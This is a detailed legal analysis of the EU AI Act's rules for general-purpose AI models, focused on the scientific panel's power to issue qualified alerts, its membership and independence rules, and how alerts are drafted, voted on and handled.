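# Qualified alerts from the EU's AI scientific panel and the scrutiny of general-purpose AI providers

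## EU rules for the most capable AI models and who enforces them

A qualified alert is a formal warning about an AI model that a panel of independent experts can send to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). The panel gets this power from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which the Commission's *AI Act* overview describes as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and sets stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm. Qualified alerts belong to a shorter part of the Act, which covers the models these products are built on. The few companies that build the most capable models have safety duties under the Act that other developers do not.

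### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models". A model counts as one if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. This definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, applies however the company releases the model, so it covers both models that anyone can download and models behind a paid service. It excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

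The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for a fee or for free. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on these models that a provider need not have an office in the EU, so a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou comes under the rules once it offers its model in the EU.

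The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Since high-impact capabilities are defined relative to other models and not by a fixed level of danger, on a literal reading a model could stop qualifying when its rivals overtook it, even if it had not become any safer.

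Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act also uses computing power as a rule of thumb. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion of these steps per second, would reach the threshold in under twelve days of continuous running.

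Training compute is a crude proxy, and the Act has a second way to cover models that the compute threshold misses. The European Commission's *Article 51* text lets the Commission decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include capability evaluation results, the number of users, how well the model scales and which tools it can access. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

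### Four duties for providers of systemic-risk models

Every provider of a general-purpose model has documents to produce. A chart by a law firm, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55(1) of the Act adds four duties. The provider must:

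- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully so that the provider can find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess the systemic risks that the model may create, and mitigate them;
- keep track of serious incidents, report them and address them;
- protect the model with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An alarming result in a laboratory test does not meet this definition on its own. It would matter more under the first two duties, on evaluation and mitigation.

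These duties are broad and do not specify how many tests a provider must run or how much risk may remain after mitigation. They also do not require providers to write a safety framework, at least not under that name.

### The Code of Practice and safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the practical detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. These providers may meet their obligations in other ways, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter described it as "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's obligations, in a statement reproduced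 on the AI Act website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

A company that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses systemic risks and keeps them within limits. A provider that has not signed the Code may have no document of that name, but it must still fulfil all four duties.

Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign in the summer of 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was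 still not on the list a year later. The big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on it either.

Probably fewer than 21 companies have taken on the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the chapter is optional for providers that are not developing a systemic-risk model and do not intend to build one. Several of the smaller signatories may well be in that position, but the public list does not show which ones.

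The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Code gives no "presumption of conformity", the legal rule under which a product that meets an official standard counts as lawful until someone shows otherwise. The EU's legislators made this explicit in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory has broken Article 55. A European harmonised standard does carry the presumption, to the extent that it covers the duties in question.

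Companies that have not signed the Code face a less predictable test. Under *Article 55(2)*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are good enough. The Commission also assesses signatories, but they know in advance which text it will start from.

### Who enforces the rules

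Member states do much of the supervision of AI systems, but only the Commission has authority over general-purpose models. It can demand information from providers, fine them and evaluate their models.

The AI Office does this work day to day. It is part of the Commission, the EU's political executive, and is not a separate agency or an independent regulator. Article 3 provides that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so an expert who writes to the AI Office is writing to the Commission.

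Three other bodies advise:

- The Board brings together representatives of the member states, gives the Commission opinions on matters such as the adequacy of codes of practice, and hears from the AI Office about measures against providers.
- The Advisory Forum gives technical advice on questions such as standards and problems of implementation, with members from universities, civil society and industry and permanent seats for EU agencies such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA.
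- The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises on general-purpose models and systemic risks, and it is the body that can issue a qualified alert.

The Commission set the panel's working rules in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Filling the seats took more than another year. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a Commission press release of 1 June 2026, announced the members of the panel and the Advisory Forum, all of whom serve for two years.

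### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties of model providers, including the four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including with fines, began only a year later, on 2 August 2026, as its published answers on the Act had set out (European Commission, 2025). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as now the world's top AI regulator.

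Six days earlier, on 27 July 2026, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) had taken effect. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, but not the rules for models. It also leaves unchanged the articles that matter most for qualified alerts: the classification of models and the duties of their providers (Articles 51 to 55), the Board, the forum and the panel (Articles 65 to 68), the Commission's powers over model providers (Articles 88 to 94) and the fines (Article 101).

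The legislators did change some nearby provisions. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code of practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding secondary legislation, because the legislators thought that step unnecessary for a document with so little legal force. Article 55 still contains the phrase "approved code of practice", which now fits the procedure poorly, but the recitals make clear that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

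A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement, but it doesn't specify an amount, which is still set through the EU's ordinary budget procedure. Under the revised Article 69, member states that ask the panel's experts for help may have to pay them at the same rate as the Commission does.

The largest change is to Article 75. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would normally include a company's chatbot built on its own model. For these systems, the Office gains detailed powers to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. If a national authority suspects an infringement and asks the Office to look into it, the Office must either announce that it intends to act or give its reasons for not acting within four months. These changes apply only to AI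 systems. To address concerns about the model itself, the Commission must still use its older powers over model providers, and warnings from the scientific panel have a separate legal basis in Article 90.

Article 90, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, allows the panel to send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to. An alert concerns a model, whereas a safety framework is a company's plan for managing risk. Can the panel's suspicion about one model lead the EU to judge the provider's safety framework inadequate?

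## The scientific panel: members, tasks and independence

The scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model, but it cannot order a company to change one. Article 68 of the AI Act makes it an advisory body for the AI Office. The tasks in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* text are to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks of general-purpose models at Union level;
- help develop benchmarks, templates and other tools for evaluating models;
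- advise on how to classify models, including which of them have systemic risk;
- support national market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, when they ask for help or work on cross-border cases;
- support the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", which deals with disputes over one country's restrictions on an AI system.

This list does not include judging whether a provider's safety framework is good enough. But the words "in particular" show that the list is not exhaustive, so the AI Office could still ask panel members for advice on a framework.

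Most of the panel's listed tasks are advisory. The experts help the AI Office answer questions, such as how to measure training compute. But under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, which sets the panel's working rules, members may also decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative, without needing permission.

Article 92(2) of the Act also allows the Commission to appoint experts, including individual panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission has some need for this help because its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

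If the Commission picks an evaluator who is already working on a related task for the panel, it must consider whether the evaluation could harm the expert's impartiality on the existing task. If so, it gives the existing task to another member. The rule covers tasks that the Commission has assigned but does not mention alerts that members began themselves. On its wording, an expert could therefore help to write an alert about a model and then evaluate the same model for the Commission. The provider would have clear grounds to question the evaluator's impartiality, so the Commission would be wise to choose someone else.

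### How the Commission chose the 60 members

The Commission sets the panel's size after consulting the Board, and it chose the maximum of 60 members for the first panel. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The European Commission began its search for experts on 16 June 2025 with a press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and the search closed in mid-September. Hundreds of people applied, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the AI Act negotiations, though the article gives only his personal views.

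Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and a record in at least one of eight fields listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The fields include model evaluation, cyber offence, providers' own security and the measurement of computing power. Two others are closely related to safety frameworks. Risk assessment includes "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Risk mitigation includes internal audits, incident response and "scaling policies", in which companies tie stricter safeguards to more capable models. So the Commission was looking for people who could read a company's framework critically, even though Article 68 does not explicitly assign the panel that task.

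The Implementing Regulation also calls for one to three nationals from each EU country and each of the three other members of the European Economic Area (EEA): Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Together these nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

Zenner disliked the national quotas, which he said member states had pushed the Commission to accept. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready to work on the most advanced models. The rules let the Commission pass over a country that has no qualified applicant, or whose seat would leave a gap in the panel's expertise, and Zenner urged the Commission to use this exception.

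All 27 EU countries have at least one national on the list of members that the European Commission published, and seven have three, the maximum. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without one. EU and EEA nationals hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum, so the Commission could have given only one more seat to people from elsewhere. The other 11 seats went to two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. These figures don't show that the quotas kept better candidates out, since the Commission had a large field to choose from.

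The quotas are also based on members' nationality, regardless of where they work. The panel's Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge, as do an Italian and a Spanish member. Another Italian member works at Oxford.

Most members are academics, and ten of them belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The non-academics work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. They include Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both were in post by late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported their meeting with the chair of the Board.

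### What counts as independence

The AI Act requires every member to be independent from "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", but it does not define independence. Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation defines it by requiring that, throughout the term, an expert be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". The requirement ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

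Those last words narrow the rule considerably. The Act's definition of a provider includes any organisation, even a public one, that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A university that runs a home-made chatbot for its students is probably a provider. Without the qualification, the rule would exclude all of that university's professors. It would also exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with OpenAI. The qualification is most sensibly read as applying to both jobs and contracts, so that only ties strong enough to affect an expert's judgment count.

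The Commission's call for applications was worded more strictly. It ruled out any contract with a provider from the day of the application to the end of the term and left out the qualification. But a call cannot amend a regulation, so if the Commission tried to dismiss a sitting member over a trivial contract, the member could point to the looser wording of Article 10.

An earlier draft of the Implementing Regulation required experts to have no conflict of interest of any kind, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). Work for a think tank or for copyright holders therefore does not disqualify an expert. There is also no waiting period, so someone who left an AI company a month before applying was eligible, and a member can join one the day after their term ends.

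A tie that passes this test, marked "No" in the middle column of the table, does not automatically exclude a person but may still be a conflict of interest. The Commission defines conflicts more broadly, including any interest that could compromise, or reasonably be perceived to compromise, an expert's ability to act independently and in the public interest. It requires every applicant to declare such interests on a form.

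| Tie | Automatic bar? | On the declaration form? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at an AI company | Yes | Yes |
| Personal contract with an AI company | Yes in the call; in Article 10, only if it could affect independence | Yes, if it is professional |
| Job at an AI company that ended before the application | No | Yes, for the past five years |
| Grant from an AI company to the member's research institute | No | Yes, for the past five years |
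| Shares in an AI company | No | Yes, above a set value or with 5% of the votes |
| A spouse, parent or child with such interests | No | Yes, if they could seem to undermine independence |

Commission staff then decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations and biographies on its website, but it told applicants that it would ask search engines not to show their forms in results.

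### Evaluators and authors of the Code

The rules are hardest to apply to experts from organisations that test models for AI companies. A member might, for example, work for a non-profit that OpenAI pays to look for dangerous capabilities in its models. The contract is between OpenAI and the non-profit. The member is neither employed by a provider nor personally in a contractual relationship with one, so the literal wording of Article 10 does not exclude them.

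The form may not reveal the problem either. The member must name the employer and declare any grants or sponsorship the employer received, but a fee for testing a model is not obviously "research support". The employer's clients may come up only under the last question, which asks about anything else that could seem to undermine independence, so it is largely up to the member whether to mention them.

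The AI Office takes a broader view of independence for the outside evaluators that providers use. It is developing a system for scoring them, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". An AI company can have financial influence over people by funding their employer. A testing organisation that earned half its income from one AI company would presumably score badly, yet its staff could still meet the panel's independence test.

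Helping to draft the Code of Practice also raises a question about an expert's independence. Article 10 does not cover this work, because it did not make anyone an employee or contractor of a provider. The declaration form covers expert opinions given in a regulatory process, which probably include work on the Code. But the Commission organised the drafting and has since judged the Code adequate, so it is unlikely to treat a role in the drafting as a conflict of interest.

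A panel member's role in writing the Code's safety chapter could still matter in a dispute about a safety framework. If a provider follows the chapter exactly and still releases a model that worries the panel, that member may be slow to accept that following it was not enough. The member could also be biased against providers, remembering what a clause was meant to achieve and holding them to more than it requires. On the other hand, someone who wrote the chapter knows it as well as anyone.

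Zenner makes a similar case for experts with industry ties in general. The best experts are often connected to AI companies through research grants, testing contracts or policy work, and he thinks the panel needs outsiders who have uncovered risks in those companies' models. Testing an unreleased model usually requires the company's cooperation, so a rule against all contact would exclude many of the people who have done it. Zenner accepts industry ties as long as a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The Commission is stricter, as it assesses each expert separately and its call forbids personal testing contracts.

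The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, took the opposite view before the Commission had written the rules. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL argued that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It concluded that the Commission therefore cannot "actively manage" conflicts, as the Act requires, and must avoid them entirely. About six weeks later, ICCL repeated in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict.

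The letter is less convincing on where 60 such people would come from. It quotes an American antitrust official who finds it increasingly rare to meet a truly neutral academic expert, yet predicts that the Commission will have no difficulty finding neutral experts because European governments fund the best academics. Both could be true only if publicly funded academics have mostly avoided the influence the letter describes. As a fallback, it proposes putting experts with conflicts of interest on the Advisory Forum, where they could give advice but not issue alerts.

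ICCL's legal warning is stronger. If the panel is not objectively impartial, providers will be able to overturn decisions in court, as happened in *D&A Pharma*, a pharmaceuticals case the EU's Court of Justice decided in March 2024. An alert isn't a decision against a provider, so the danger grows the more the Commission relies on it. If the Commission found a safety framework inadequate largely because of an alert, the provider's lawyers would search the declarations of everyone who worked on the alert, above all for links to competitors.

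Links to the provider itself would create the opposite risk, that the panel stays silent. Both risks are greatest during drafting. An alert needs the votes of a majority of members, so one person with a conflict is unlikely to decide the outcome. But the Commission normally gives a task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. One compromised expert among these three can do much more damage. Keeping members with a conflict out of the drafting is therefore probably the Commission's most useful safeguard. If the majority is counted over all 60 members, each member kept out of the vote makes an alert harder to pass.

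Experts can also receive money from donors who are not providers. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The report concerns a different panel and is not evidence against the EU's experts. But Article 10 would not exclude someone with such a donor. The EU form would reveal the tie if the donor had an interest in AI and had supported the member's research within the past five years.

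If a member breaks the independence rules, the Commission may, but need not, dismiss them and appoint a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The panel's secretariat is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

### How far the panel depends on the Commission

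The rules do much less to keep the panel independent of the Commission. Members may not take instructions from anyone, which must include the Commission, but the Commission selects them and decides whether to renew their terms. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. LexisNexis reported that the chair no longer needs the Commission's endorsement, but Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation still leaves the appointment to the Commission.

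The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, and the members can adopt them only with its agreement. Those rules cover voting and can add further steps for issuing an alert, so the experts cannot simplify their own procedure if the secretariat objects. The Commission chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair.

The Commission can also influence the panel through its power to dismiss members. The Implementing Regulation allows dismissal when a member resigns or breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications adds a much vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". There is no sign that the Commission has used this ground, and an expert dismissed on it could argue that the Regulation doesn't allow it.

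Much of this is ordinary for an expert group that advises a public authority, and it has practical advantages. Only the Commission can act on the panel's advice about general-purpose models, and experts can advise it better if they know what it is working on. At a meeting in November 2026, the AI Office told members which of its priorities needed scientific input and invited them to suggest other topics, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The arrangement would become a problem if the experts suspected a risk that the Commission preferred not to pursue, for instance during trade talks with the provider's home country. Members could still prepare an alert and vote on it, but they would be acting against the wishes of the Commission, which decides whether to renew their terms.

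The Commission pays panel members only when it has appointed them as rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office requested. If the Office asks the panel to look into a suspected risk, the three experts who do the work can be paid. Members who begin an alert on their own initiative are unpaid, although the Commission may cover their travel. Members are also unpaid for attending meetings and voting.

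An alert has to give reasons and evidence that can persuade a majority of the panel, and preparing it could take weeks. A professor may be able to fit this into a university job. A member at a small research organisation needs an employer who will pay for the time, and an employer that tests models for AI companies may be reluctant to fund a warning about one of its clients.

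## What a qualified alert is and when one can be issued

The scientific panel has been able to issue qualified alerts only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The panel's members therefore could not issue alerts during their first two months in office, though they could give advice.

The European Commission's *Article 90* text allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

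- The model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (the risk ground).
- The model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51", which would make it a model with systemic risk (the classification ground).

Neither ground mentions a breach of the Act or a defective safety framework. The panel could issue an alert about a model that looked dangerous even if its provider followed an excellent framework. If a model already counts as having systemic risk, the panel could not issue an alert just because its members thought the provider's framework was badly written. They would also have to point to a risk from the model.

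The panel can still criticise a framework in an alert, as part of its reasons for suspecting a risk. For instance, it could explain that the provider's tests would have missed the capability that worries it. But looking for breaches is the AI Office's job. The European Commission's *Recital 162* envisages that the Office will investigate possible infringements on its own initiative, after its own monitoring or when national authorities ask it to. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which help to interpret it but create no duties themselves.)

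### How much evidence the panel needs

The Act does not define "reason to suspect", but the purpose of an alert suggests that the panel needs much less than proof. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". If the panel had to prove the risk before sending an alert, the AI Office would have little left to investigate.

The Act sets a higher standard for providers than for the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a company whose model has high-impact capabilities can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to "demonstrate" this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The panel can issue an alert based on suspicion. The difference makes sense because the company has the model and its test results, while the panel can obtain the company's documents only by asking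 the Commission to request them.

The alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons, so a hunch among its 31 experts is not enough. If two research groups reported that a model helped novices plan an attack on a power grid, and the provider disputed their methods, the panel would have to explain why the results are credible enough to look into, but it would not have to settle the dispute.

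### What counts as a concrete risk at Union level

The panel may be uncertain whether the risk exists, but it must be specific about what it suspects. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an alert can concern harm that hasn't happened yet, including a catastrophe that is fairly unlikely.

The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". The most natural reading is that the panel must be able to say what the model might do, how that would cause harm and to whom. A suspicion that a particular model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software would qualify, but a general fear that powerful models will escape human control would qualify only if the panel could connect it to something the model in question has done or can do.

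"Union level" has no definition either. A fault that affects one company's customers in one city is probably too small. But the harm need not occur in every member state. If a model available throughout the EU helps people make a contagious virus, it endangers all 27 countries wherever the first outbreak happens.

It is less clear whether the risk ground covers every general-purpose model or only those with systemic risk. Three passages suggest the narrower reading. Article 90 is headed "Alerts of systemic risks", Article 68 describes the panel's task in similar terms, and the list of required contents refers to the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned". The narrower reading would exclude any risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

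The broader reading is still the better one. The risk ground refers simply to "a general-purpose AI model", as does the recital. The phrase in the list of contents can't be meant literally, because the same list applies to alerts on the classification ground, which is for models that nobody has classified yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's explainer *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) also describes the risk ground as covering general-purpose models without restriction, though it doesn't discuss the conflicting wording.

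On this reading, the panel could issue an alert about a fairly weak model with an unusual and dangerous flaw. But the provider of such a model has no duties under Article 55, so the AI Office could not find that its safety framework falls short of them. An alert on the classification ground could lead to the provider having those duties.

### How an alert can bring a model under the stricter rules

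Providers are supposed to report their most capable models themselves. Article 52 gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that the model will have them. An alert on the classification ground is therefore most useful when self-reporting fails. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes the purpose of alerts as making the AI Office aware of models that may need to be classified as having systemic risk.

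A provider may have failed to notify the European Commission, or its model may fall below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts in its questions and answers that a model below the threshold can pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or "scaffolding" (the software that gives it tools and lets it carry out long tasks).

The wording of the classification ground is slightly circular. A model meets the conditions in Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Until the Commission decides this, the model cannot meet the second condition, so the panel could never suspect that it does. Recital 163 avoids the problem by referring to the criteria that "would lead to" classification. The panel should therefore ask whether the model fits the criteria the Commission would apply.

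The Act lists these criteria in an annex (Prighter's *Annex XIII*). They include the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the size or quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from the cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. Using energy consumption could help the panel, because outsiders can sometimes estimate a data centre's energy use without access to the company's records. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", so a model does not have to meet every criterion.

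If the Commission designates the model, the provider takes on the four duties in Article 55. Six months after the designation at the earliest, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should learn of a designation even if they never see the alert that led to it.

Designation matters for safety frameworks because it creates the legal duties that the AI Office can judge them against. Before designation, the company may have had no legal duty to assess systemic risks. Afterwards, it needs a framework or some other adequate way to meet Article 55. An alert that leads to designation does not show that the company's existing safeguards were inadequate.

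### The wrong cross-reference in Article 52

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", which is the risk ground. One would expect it to refer to point (b), the classification ground, since designation is a form of classification.

The mismatch predates the Act's adoption, so late renumbering did not cause it. Algolia's *Article 52b*, an earlier draft, already referred to point (a) of the article on alerts. The two grounds were also in their present order in *Article 68h*, the version of that article that member states' representatives endorsed in February 2024. The EU's legislators left the reference unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

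A drafting mistake is more likely than a deliberate choice to let an alert lead to designation only if the panel suspected a concrete risk and not merely impressive capabilities. Recital 113 presents classification as the purpose of alerts, and the European Commission's text of Article 51 allows designation after a qualified alert without limiting it to one ground.

The mistake should make little practical difference, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it could do so using the information in an alert sent on the classification ground. The panel could also cite both grounds whenever the facts supported them, which would leave the provider less to dispute.

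### Dangerous models that may not be general-purpose

Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models, so a dangerous but specialised model can fall outside the panel's power. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a model that designs proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

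Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. That alone would not prevent designation, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output. The obstacle is that the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and ESM3 generates proteins. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model.

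The panel could make the same argument in an alert, since the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. But it would need stronger evidence than this paper provides. The paper's risk ratings are subjective judgments based on the model's documentation and have not been confirmed by experiments, and other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world danger.

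### What an alert must contain

Article 90(3) requires an alert to give reasons and to include at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, which can include information it gathered on its own initiative.

The panel does not have to name a legal provision that the provider has broken or propose a remedy. Article 90 and the Implementing Regulation also do not require it to hear from the provider before issuing an alert. Doing so may still be wise when secrecy isn't essential, because the provider can correct factual errors that would otherwise weaken the alert.

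### The vote

The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum number of members for drafting an alert on their own initiative. Getting the alert approved is harder, because Article 18 requires a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members", which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission justifies this requirement in the recitals by citing the possible implications of an alert for the provider.

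The majority is counted from all members, not only those who vote. If 45 members voted and 30 supported the alert, it would fail by one vote. A member who abstains, misses the vote or sits out because of a conflict of interest has the same effect as one who votes no. If a member left and the seat stayed empty, 30 votes would be enough. The words "at least" may allow the panel's rules of procedure to require a larger majority, but the rules cannot lower the threshold.

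These rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. The Implementing Regulation does not exclude alerts from this procedure. It could help the panel reach 31 votes, since members who never replied would count as agreeing. But if a single objection were enough to stop the procedure, any member could force a normal vote.

Approving an alert by silence would be risky, because the provider could argue that 31 experts had not really decided anything. A recorded vote would remove that argument. The rules of procedure should settle the matter. The Commission must publish them, but its page on the panel did not include them when last updated on 5 November 2026.

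### Withdrawing or correcting an alert

The panel sends its alerts through a secure online interface, which the AI Office must provide. The interface must also let the panel withdraw, correct or modify an alert. The panel might do this if, for example, the provider fixes a reported flaw or another laboratory fails to reproduce a worrying result.

The Implementing Regulation does not specify who may make these changes or whether they need a new vote. A sensible rule would let the rapporteur correct a wrong email address alone, but require 31 votes to withdraw an alert or to replace the suspected risk with a different one. Otherwise a few members could undo the majority's decision, or send the AI Office a warning the majority never approved.

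### Whether the panel's alerts must be public

Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires the panel to work transparently and lists what its secretariat must publish. The list includes the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides when carrying out its tasks under Article 68(3), but it does not mention qualified alerts.

One can argue that an alert is such an opinion. Article 68(3) names alerting the AI Office as one of the panel's tasks, and Article 7 of the Implementing Regulation refers to preparing alerts "or other tasks", which implies that an alert is a task too. But elsewhere Article 7 lists tasks under Article 68(3) and Article 90 separately, and the Implementing Regulation has a separate chapter for alerts, with a secure channel for sending them. The Commission could also easily have added "alerts" to the list if it had wanted to publish every one.

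The text does not settle whether alerts must be published, but the answer may matter less than it seems. Even opinions stay unpublished where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert that explained how to make a model produce a weapon would surely be withheld, at least in part. Panel members also have a duty of confidentiality, so they could not simply give the file to a newspaper if they lost a vote, or if they won one and the AI Office did nothing.

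The panel could therefore send an alert without the public knowing. On 25 November 2026, the European Commission described the panel's work since early October without mentioning an alert, but the panel may still have sent one. The one partial exception to this secrecy is that if the panel holds a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence for an alert, the Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

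### How an alert differs from other warnings

The AI Office can learn about a dangerous model in several other ways, some better suited to showing that a company has broken the rules.

| Warning | Who gives it | What it is about | Must it allege a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel's members | A suspected risk, or a model that may have systemic risk | No |
| Panel opinion | The panel | Any question within its tasks | No |
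| Member's public warning | One expert | Whatever the expert chooses | No |
| Complaint under Article 89 | A company that builds on the model | A provider's breach of the Act | Yes |
| Serious-incident report | The model's provider | Serious harm that has already happened | No |
| Whistleblower's disclosure | Someone with a professional link to a provider or deployer | A possible violation | Yes |

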